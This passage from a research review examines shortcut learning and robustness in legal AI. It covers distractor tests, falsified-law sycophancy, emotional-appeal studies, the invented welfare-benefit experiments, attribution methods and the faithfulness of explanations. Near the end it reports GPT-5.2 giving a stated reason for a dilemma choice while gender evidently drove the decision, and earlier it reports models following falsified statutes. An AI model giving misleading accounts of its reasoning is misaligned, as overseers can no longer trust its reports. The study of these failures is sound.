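The researchers tested 13 models, with 100 test cases for each configuration. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were near the frontier in 2025, lost little or no accuracy on four of the five tasks, including finding the exemptions that apply to each asset and calculating the total value that creditors could take. All the reasoning models did substantially worse on the hardest task, which was to choose the most favourable set of laws and list how much of each exemption to apply to each asset. Irrelevant facts, with or without opinions, caused the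 largest losses. Adding assets alone affected GPT-5 much less. Its F1 score on this task fell by only 0.034 when the number of assets increased from two to eight.

The added statements were the same in every task, so the models could evidently ignore them in the simpler tasks. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because a total counts as correct if it is within 5% of the right figure. A small mistake about one asset may therefore not affect the score for the total, but it can still make an entry in the full list wrong.

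The losses don't show that the models had learned a spurious correlation, because Servantez and colleagues designed many of the irrelevant facts to look relevant. A model that counts the nephew's savings, for example, has made a legal error about ownership.

### Filler and typing errors

Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks overstate how well models would serve people without lawyers. Experts have already ordered the facts in a benchmark question and removed the irrelevant ones, whereas someone facing eviction may bury the important date in a long story.

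Researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, all small models from 2024 or 2025, on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law exams. In one test, they put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In another, they inserted two such sentences between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer options. They also added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word.

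Accuracy generally fell when Lou and Shin added filler to the questions, and the ranking of the three models changed. They report the scores only in charts and draw no firm conclusions from them. The sample is small for detecting such changes. If the filler turned 12 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right, accuracy would fall by seven points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. Lou and Shin also removed the line breaks from the padded questions. If the original questions kept theirs, some of the loss may come from the formatting.

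Scenery doesn't favour any answer option, so a loss of accuracy here is evidence of distraction rather than a shortcut. Typing errors, however, could become a spurious feature in outcome prediction. If people without lawyers make more of them and lose more often, a model could learn to predict a loss from misspelled words. Testing with exam questions can't detect this, because the correct answer to an exam question doesn't depend on who asks it.

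### False statements of law

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* tested whether models follow a legal source that contains false information. The researchers used a language model to help write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU law affects another, for example by repealing it. Seven models answered the questions without any documents, with the genuine laws, and with versions altered in details such as a date or the scope of an exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading.

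The paper summarises the results with four indices. Let R be accuracy without documents, G accuracy with the genuine laws and A accuracy with the altered ones. The formulas for the first three simplify to ratios of error rates:

- The grounding inefficiency index is (1 − G) / (1 − R). It is low when the genuine laws correct many of the model's errors.
- The parametric override index is (1 − R) / (1 − A). It is low when the altered laws displace much of what the model knew.
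- The citation sycophancy index is (1 − G) / (1 − A). A low value is supposed to indicate too much deference to false sources.
- The artifact exploitation index is max(0, I − N) / (1 − N), where I is accuracy when the model has to pick out the wrong options, and N is accuracy when "none of the provided options is correct" replaces the right one. A high value is supposed to indicate reliance on patterns in the options.

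The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with the sycophancy index calculated from them.

| Model | No documents | Genuine laws | Altered laws | Citation sycophancy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
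| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |

Six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing when given the altered laws, so the false text led them to wrong answers rather than merely confusing them. GPT-OSS 120B scored 62.6% without documents and 13.4% with the altered laws, so at least 49.2% of the questions were ones it answered correctly without documents and incorrectly with the altered laws.

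The researchers also conclude that larger models defer more to false sources, but the index makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. A model that makes better use of genuine laws gets a lower index even if it resists altered ones equally well. The two GPT-OSS models were almost equally accurate with altered laws, and nearly all the difference between their indices comes from their accuracy with genuine laws. The larger Qwen model resisted the altered laws slightly better than the smaller one.

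The paper's contrast with medicine also varies by model. GPT-OSS 120B still answered 54.8% of medical questions correctly when given misleading context, but the four smallest models did worse with misleading medical context than with altered laws.

A model that follows an altered regulation fails by deferring to a source, as GPT-5.2 did with invented legal authority in *Which Changes Matter?* It isn't relying on a spurious feature in the usual sense, because the text of a law is legally relevant, and a lawyer who couldn't check a forged copy might reach the same wrong answer. Trusting a false statement because of its official formatting would be closer to a shortcut. Researchers could test for this by presenting the same false statement once as a regulation and once as an anonymous comment.

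### Emotional appeals in rule-based decisions

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found almost no effect from irrelevant information. They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, each with explicit rules that determine the answer. In one, a lender must refuse anyone with a credit score below 680, and the applicant's score is 672. One version of this case adds a distressing story about the applicant's housing. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length, to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of extra text.

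The study covered eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The paper classes four of the eight as frontier models, but these were mostly the smaller or faster versions that developers sell alongside their best ones. Across 16,564 valid answers, the emotional stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The two answers differed in only 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs, and the changes went in both directions almost equally often.

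The models usually responded to relevant facts. When the researchers changed a decisive fact, such as raising the credit score to 700, the models gave the right answer 82.2% of the time, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the grade appeals. The models' resistance to emotional stories is less impressive in those two appeals, because they often failed to respond to relevant evidence too.

The effect stayed small when Chun and Elkins removed the instruction to ignore personal stories (+1.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +4.6). In the hardest version, which put the story among the facts and deleted the rules that made it inadmissible, the shift was +2.4 points (−1.1 to +5.8). They treat shifts of up to 3 points as negligible, so this interval doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. To check whether the models had memorised common rules, they also tested unusual thresholds, such as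 a credit score of 723. Three models got all these cases right, with or without the emotional story.

A trial using stronger stories written by another language model is harder to interpret. The average shift was only +0.6 points (−3.6 to +4.8), but 43% of the paired answers reportedly changed. Either the stories made the answers much less stable without favouring one side, or the pairing matched answers from different cases.

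The evidence closest to legal practice comes from five additional immigration cases. Across 14,183 valid answers, emotional stories had a small but consistent effect, raising the rate of favourable decisions by 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.1). The effect was larger for Llama-3-8B, an old and small model, at 6.1 points (3.2 to 8.7). In a case about the deadline for claiming asylum, stories of torture and persecution had no effect on any model.

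### Why the findings differ

The most plausible explanation is that the tasks leave different amounts of room for discretion. A credit score of 672 is below 680 whatever else is in the file, so sympathy would have to make a model break an explicit rule. In sentencing, the law often permits a range, and no rule determines whether the right term is 34 months or 36. The form of the answer also matters, because a slight tendency can add two months to a sentence but changes an approval decision only in a borderline case. The same tendency could therefore be detectable in the study by Hu and colleagues but not in the one by Chun and Elkins.

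Chun and Elkins's three deliberately ambiguous cases offer weak support for this. Emotional stories shifted decisions in these cases by 2.3 points (−2.7 to +7.1). The shift was 8.2 points (−1.5 to +17.9) in a case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", but both intervals include zero.

The statutes determine every answer in the cases used by Servantez and colleagues, so discretion doesn't explain their results. The number of steps in a task seems to matter. Comparing a credit score with a threshold takes one step, while the hardest bankruptcy task requires a model to track many assets and limits at once.

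The type of distraction probably matters too. An emotional story is easy to recognise as irrelevant to a credit rule. In every case where Chun and Elkins included one, the reasoning displayed by DeepSeek R1 explicitly rejected it. A defendant's gender appears as an ordinary detail, with no obvious sign that it should be ignored, and an altered regulation looks like the law the model is supposed to apply.

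Differences between models are a weaker explanation. Hu and colleagues found no significant effect of model size, release date or country of origin on fairness, and even the strongest models in the bankruptcy study had trouble with the hardest task. But no study varied the task, the distraction and the model separately. A researcher could do so by adding the same hardship story and the same gender swap to a loan application and a sentencing case, then testing the same models on all the versions.

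None of these studies tested a model released since mid-2026, so they can't show how the newest models behave. *TriBench-Ko* suggests progress may be uneven. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the F1 score rose from 0.797 to 0.923 on the items about sensitivity to the prompt, but only from 0.784 to 0.845 on those about demographic bias.

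## Tests that withhold the facts, use known rules or inspect explanations

Editing the facts of a case tests only the feature that someone chose to edit. Researchers can also look for shortcuts by withholding the legally relevant facts, training a model on artificial cases whose governing rule they wrote, or examining which parts of a text the model seems to have used.

### Predicting the outcome without the facts

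A partial-input baseline is a model trained only on details of each case that wouldn't be enough for a lawyer to decide it, such as the length of the text, the court and date, the headings or the stock sentences. If the baseline predicts the outcomes of held-out cases much better than always giving the most common answer would, the dataset contains a cue that a larger model could also learn.

The classifier given only the surnames of ECtHR judges was a baseline of this kind, and so was the employment tribunal model restricted to 200 suspicious phrases.

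The difference between a baseline's score and the score of a model with the full text doesn't show how many of the full model's correct answers came from the legal facts. Suppose a model given only the length of the facts is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, and a model with the full text is right in 820. The full model may have reached all 820 correct answers from the legal facts, and none from length.

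It is better to compare the full model's accuracy on cases where length points to the right answer with its accuracy on cases where length misleads. If the model ignored length and the two groups were equally hard, it would be right in about 82% of each. If it were instead right in 630 of the 700 cases where length points to the right answer (90%) but only 190 of the 300 where length misleads (63%), there would be reason to suspect a shortcut, though only a test that edits the length could confirm it.

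A low baseline score doesn't show that the dataset is free of spurious cues either. Suppose a stock phrase accompanies violations before the registry changes its template and non-violations afterwards. A baseline given only the phrase or only the date could score at chance, while a model given both would do very well. The baseline may also be too simple to find a cue that a larger model would learn.

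Someone with legal knowledge has to decide what to withhold, because details that look like metadata can be legally relevant. For example, the date of an application, together with the date of the last domestic decision, shows whether the applicant met the deadline.

A researcher can train a new model on the partial input, which tests the dataset, or delete the facts from an existing model's input, which shows how that model behaves with almost nothing to work from. The model may behave differently on a complete case. With a prompted model, deletion is usually the only option, and memorisation can then inflate the score, as it may have done when models answered exam questions from the options alone.

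*Investigating the State-of-the-Art Performance and Explainability of Legal Judgment Prediction* (Bhambhoria, Dahan and Zhu, 2021) compared a complex model with a simple one. Longformer, a language model designed for long texts, achieved the best results at the time, but the analysis suggested that the improvement came from spurious correlations. XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, performed comparably.

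This result suggests that the larger model gained little from its greater language ability. Bhambhoria and colleagues also conclude that XGBoost avoided spurious correlations, but a comparable score can't establish that. In the audit of ECtHR cases, small decision trees almost matched BERT using words such as "represented". A lawyer can spot such cues more easily in a simple model, but the model can rely on them just as heavily as a larger one.

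### An invented welfare benefit

With real judgments, nobody can write down the complete rule that the courts applied, so it is hard to list what a model has failed to learn. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this difficulty by inventing a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only if all six conditions are met:

1. The person has reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
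2. The person paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person isn't absent from the UK.
5. The person has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond it if the patient is an out-patient.

A program generated 2,400 training cases, each with 12 relevant values and 52 irrelevant ones. In half of the cases, the person qualified. The other 1,200 were in six groups of 200, each designed to fail a particular condition. The program set their remaining values at random, so most of these people failed several conditions. Three small neural networks trained on the data were right in 98.75% to 99.25% of 2,000 new cases.

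Bench-Capon then created cases that met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100. Two of the networks awarded the benefit at any age. The third network's decisions depended partly on age, but its thresholds were much too low and differed by 15 years between men and women. All three ignored the condition on distance.

The networks could do this and still score 99% because people who failed one condition often failed others too. A network that checks only one condition catches the 200 cases designed to fail it. If each condition fails by chance half the time in the other 1,000 cases, the network also catches 500 of those. Under the same assumption, a network that checks k conditions misses about 200(6 − k)/2ᵏ of the 1,200 cases in which the person doesn't qualify.

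| Conditions checked | Unqualified people missed | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |

### A test set for each condition

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with current software. They built one test set for the condition on age and gender and another for the condition on distance. In each set, everyone meets the other five conditions, so a network can score well only if it has learned the one being tested. They also trained networks on a second kind of data, in which every unqualified person fails exactly one condition.

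The table shows accuracy in per cent for networks with one hidden layer, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Test with exactly one failure | Age and gender | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, often several failures | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 cases, exactly one failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 cases, often several failures | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
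| 50,000 cases, exactly one failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

A network that always predicted that the person met the condition being tested would score 42.5% on age and gender and 50% on distance. The first network barely beats that on distance. With 50,000 training cases, the network trained on overlapping failures handles age and distance far worse but scores 0.16 points higher on the ordinary test, so a developer who compared only the ordinary scores would choose it.

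The ordinary test is even easier to pass than Bench-Capon's estimate implies. We calculate from the replication's value ranges that a person with random values meets conditions 2 to 5 only 1.4% of the time. A rule that checked only those four conditions would therefore misclassify about six people in 2,400 and score 99.8%, the same as the network trained on 50,000 cases.

More data from the same source helped less than better-chosen data. Increasing the training set from 2,400 to 50,000 cases raised accuracy on distance from 50% to 64%. Keeping 2,400 cases but making each unqualified person fail only one condition raised that accuracy to 86%.

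The researchers found a similar gap with a real rule. They represented the Dutch law on wrongful acts as ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on 500 cases. The networks were 98–99% accurate on an ordinary test but largely ignored imputability, which concerns whether the act can be attributed to the person who did it. On the test set for imputability they were 91–94% accurate, when always finding liability would score 87.5%. If all the errors were wrongful findings of liability, the networks made that mistake in about half to three quarters of the cases without imputability. (The paper elsewhere puts the figure at 87.5%, which doesn't fit its accuracy scores.)

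The networks had few chances to learn the condition. Of the 912 possible cases without liability, only 16 fail on imputability alone, so a training set with 250 cases without liability would contain about four of them.

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij later used a formal model of Article 6 of the European Convention that legal experts helped build. In this model, 32 yes-or-no factors determine five issues, and a violation requires all five. They generated 5,000 training cases and scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The networks scored 99.49 overall but 93.09 and 94.94 on the two most complex issues. Training on cases in which at most one issue failed raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08.

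When the researchers introduced errors by reversing some of the factors, the specially designed training data generally still gave better results on the single-issue tests until about 40% of the factors were wrong.

### From artificial cases to judgments

These networks left out relevant conditions but didn't rely on spurious features. The 52 irrelevant values did little harm because they were random. A researcher could adapt the design to study shortcuts by making one irrelevant value match the outcome in 95% of the training cases but vary randomly in the test cases.

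The experiments show that a model can be highly accurate even if it has learned a badly incomplete rule, but they don't show how often this happens with judgments. Bench-Capon points out that people tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so real unsuccessful claims might fail on just one or two conditions. A model would then learn more about each condition from ordinary training data than from his first dataset. He considers the argument inconclusive because it assumes that claimants understand the rules.

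The networks also received each fact as a clean value. A text classifier has to find the facts in prose, where it can misread them or rely on the registry's numbering instead. OpenExempt uses a program to generate bankruptcy cases from statutes. Its test is closer to legal practice because language models have to read the facts and the law. But the method works only for rules precise enough to program, and much of the law depends on terms such as "reasonable" that nobody can reduce to a list of values.

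Lawyers building a single-condition test from real judgments would have to find cases in which only one condition is in doubt and every other is clearly met. To do that, they would need to know the rule in advance. Bench-Capon makes the same point about his networks. He could detect the conditions they had missed only because he already knew what they should have learned.

### Attribution scores

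Attribution methods seem to offer a way around this, because they score the parts of the input without requiring a statement of the rule. Integrated gradients, the method in the 2022 ECtHR study, compares a text x with a neutral baseline b, such as blank filler. It moves from b to x in small steps and adds up how strongly the model's output F responds to each part of the input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

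The scores for all the parts add up to F(x) − F(b), the total change in the output.

Models that follow different rules can get the same attribution scores. Let x₁ be 1 if a text describes an unlawful detention and x₂ be 1 if it contains a stock phrase, with 0 as the baseline for both. One model computes F = x₁x₂, so it predicts a violation only when both are present. Another computes F = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. For a text with both features, integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each feature in both models. If a researcher deletes the phrase, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's to 0.5.

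A highlight can also correctly identify the facts a model uses without showing how the model uses them. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, tested this on the welfare-benefit networks, for which they knew the correct rule. They used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered versions of a case, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

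With 2,400 training cases and overlapping failures, SHAP revealed the problem. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential values, and distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant values. With 50,000 cases, patient type and distance both received high scores, as they should under the correct rule. A lawyer who saw only these scores would probably have approved of them, but the network was only 64% accurate on the distance condition, so it was using the right facts incorrectly.

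### Highlights compared with rulings

Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, compared attribution scores with the paragraphs of the facts that the ECtHR cited in its rulings. They trained Legal-BERT to classify each Convention article as violated, alleged but not violated, or not alleged. They then scored the paragraphs with integrated gradients and with contrastive explanations, which measure how much masking a paragraph affects the choice between two classes.

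The rank correlation between these scores and the court's citations was very weak, with absolute values from 0.003 to 0.094. Random scores produced correlations of up to 0.045. Even a method that ranked every cited paragraph first would not have reached 1, because each paragraph is either cited or not, while rankings usually make finer distinctions. If the court cited 10% of the paragraphs, such a method would have a Spearman correlation of √(3 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.52, which is still far above the observed values.

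The researchers conclude that outcome models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The model's errors support this for one class, since it recognised only 87 of the 842 articles that the applicant had alleged and the court found not violated. For violations, which it predicted much better (F1 of 78), the weak correlation has several possible explanations:

- The model relied on something other than the facts that mattered to the court.
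- The attribution method misidentified what the model relied on.
- The citations are a poor record of what mattered. An automatic search found them, and a court may cite a paragraph as background or rely on a fact without citing it.

In one of their examples, a case about a father's access to his child, the court found no violation of the right to a fair trial, and the model predicted the same outcome. The contrastive method's top-ranked paragraph described the father's failure to submit documents, which the court had also cited and which fits the outcome. The second-ranked paragraph described someone else's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which the researchers read as supporting the father. Both paragraphs look relevant to a lawyer, but together they don't explain why the model predicted that he would lose.

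In the study's other experiment, Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to remove legal concepts from the model's internal representation of a case, then checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They found no significant effect and describe even the largest fall in F1, 0.26, as insignificant. That would be a large fall on a scale from 0 to 1, but it seems to come from comparing a score of 0.39 on one set of cases with 0.13 on another. Within a single test set, the largest fall was from 0.35 to 0.19.

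The published accuracies suggest that these test sets contained about 20 to 30 cases each, too few to rule out a considerable effect. A classifier also failed to detect many of the concepts even before the researchers removed them. The model may never have represented those concepts, which would support the researchers' conclusion, or the classifier may have had too few examples to find them.

*ILDC for CJPE* (2021) found a similar mismatch in Indian cases. It explained its model's predictions by occlusion, which hides part of the text and measures the change in the output. The passages that most affected the output differed significantly from those that legal experts chose. The model was also less accurate than the experts (78% against 94%), so some of the difference may reflect its mistakes. Experts also disagree with one another about relevance, so a mismatch with any one of them is weak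 evidence of a shortcut.

### Checking the method on later texts

Researchers can test an attribution method without asking a lawyer. To test comprehensiveness, they remove the passages the method highlights. The model's confidence in its prediction should fall if it relied on them. To test sufficiency, they give the model only those passages. It should make the same prediction if they were enough to support it.

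Suppose a model puts the probability of a violation at 90% when given the full text, 80% when given only the highlighted passages, 70% when given only the rest, and 50% when given an empty text. The full text therefore raises the probability by 40 points over the empty text. The highlighted passages alone raise it by 30 points, so normalised sufficiency is 30/40, or 0.75. Removing them from the full text lowers the probability by 20 points, so normalised comprehensiveness is 20/40, or 0.5.

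Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, applied both measures to eight attribution methods. They trained models on older texts and tested them on texts from the same period and from two later periods. The six datasets contained news, fact-checks and customer reviews, not legal documents.

Some explanation methods became more faithful to the model on later texts and others became less faithful, and these changes didn't consistently follow the model's accuracy. A method that combines attention scores with gradients was the most reliable. On Yelp reviews, it scored more than twice as high as random highlighting in every period. Integrated gradients beat random highlighting in most settings, but LIME and one version of SHAP often didn't.

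A method that works on judgments from the training period may therefore fail on judgments written after a reform, when a lawyer would most want an explanation. Both measures also share a weakness with masking tests, since broken text alone may make the model less confident. Zhao and colleagues found sufficiency untrustworthy even on texts from the training period.

They also tested select-then-predict models, in which one component chooses a passage and another makes the prediction from that passage alone. Because the prediction can't depend on text outside the passage, there is less doubt about where the evidence came from. But the passage could still contain a paragraph number or a stock phrase next to the relevant fact.

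### Reasons that language models give

A prompted model can explain its answer in ordinary language, but the explanation is also generated text and may leave out what influenced the answer. If a model lengthens a sentence because the defendant is a man but cites only the seriousness of the offence, someone who reads only that answer can't tell that the defendant's sex affected the sentence.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured whether such explanations help predict a model's answers to similar questions. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer questions about patients, employees, moral dilemmas and other subjects, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the model's answer to a similar question, usually one that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

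The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is (A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀). An increase from 75% to 80% gives 0.05/0.25 = 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained information about their behaviour. These explanations also helped the predictors more than explanations that another model wrote for the same answer.

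Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. The reason it gave was that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Gender evidently affected the decision, although it is irrelevant under the stated principle.

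The researchers found little sign that models were systematically hiding social bias. In questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common when sex, race or age did. The researchers think most failures occur because it is hard to describe how a decision weighs the main factors. That may not hold in sentencing, where a model might have learned that gender is an unacceptable reason to give.

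None of the questions came from legal cases, and each described a person in a few lines. The measure also depends on which details change between the two questions. If every version of a judgment has the same paragraph numbering, an explanation can omit the numbering without lowering its score, however much the model relies on the numbering.

A legal version could take pairs of cases in which changing the defendant's gender changed the predicted sentence more than a paraphrase did, and check how often the model's reasons mention gender. If they rarely do, the reasons would be a poor way to find that bias in unedited cases. Even frequent mentions of gender wouldn't show that the reasons would reveal a cue such as a stock phrase, which the model may be unable to describe.
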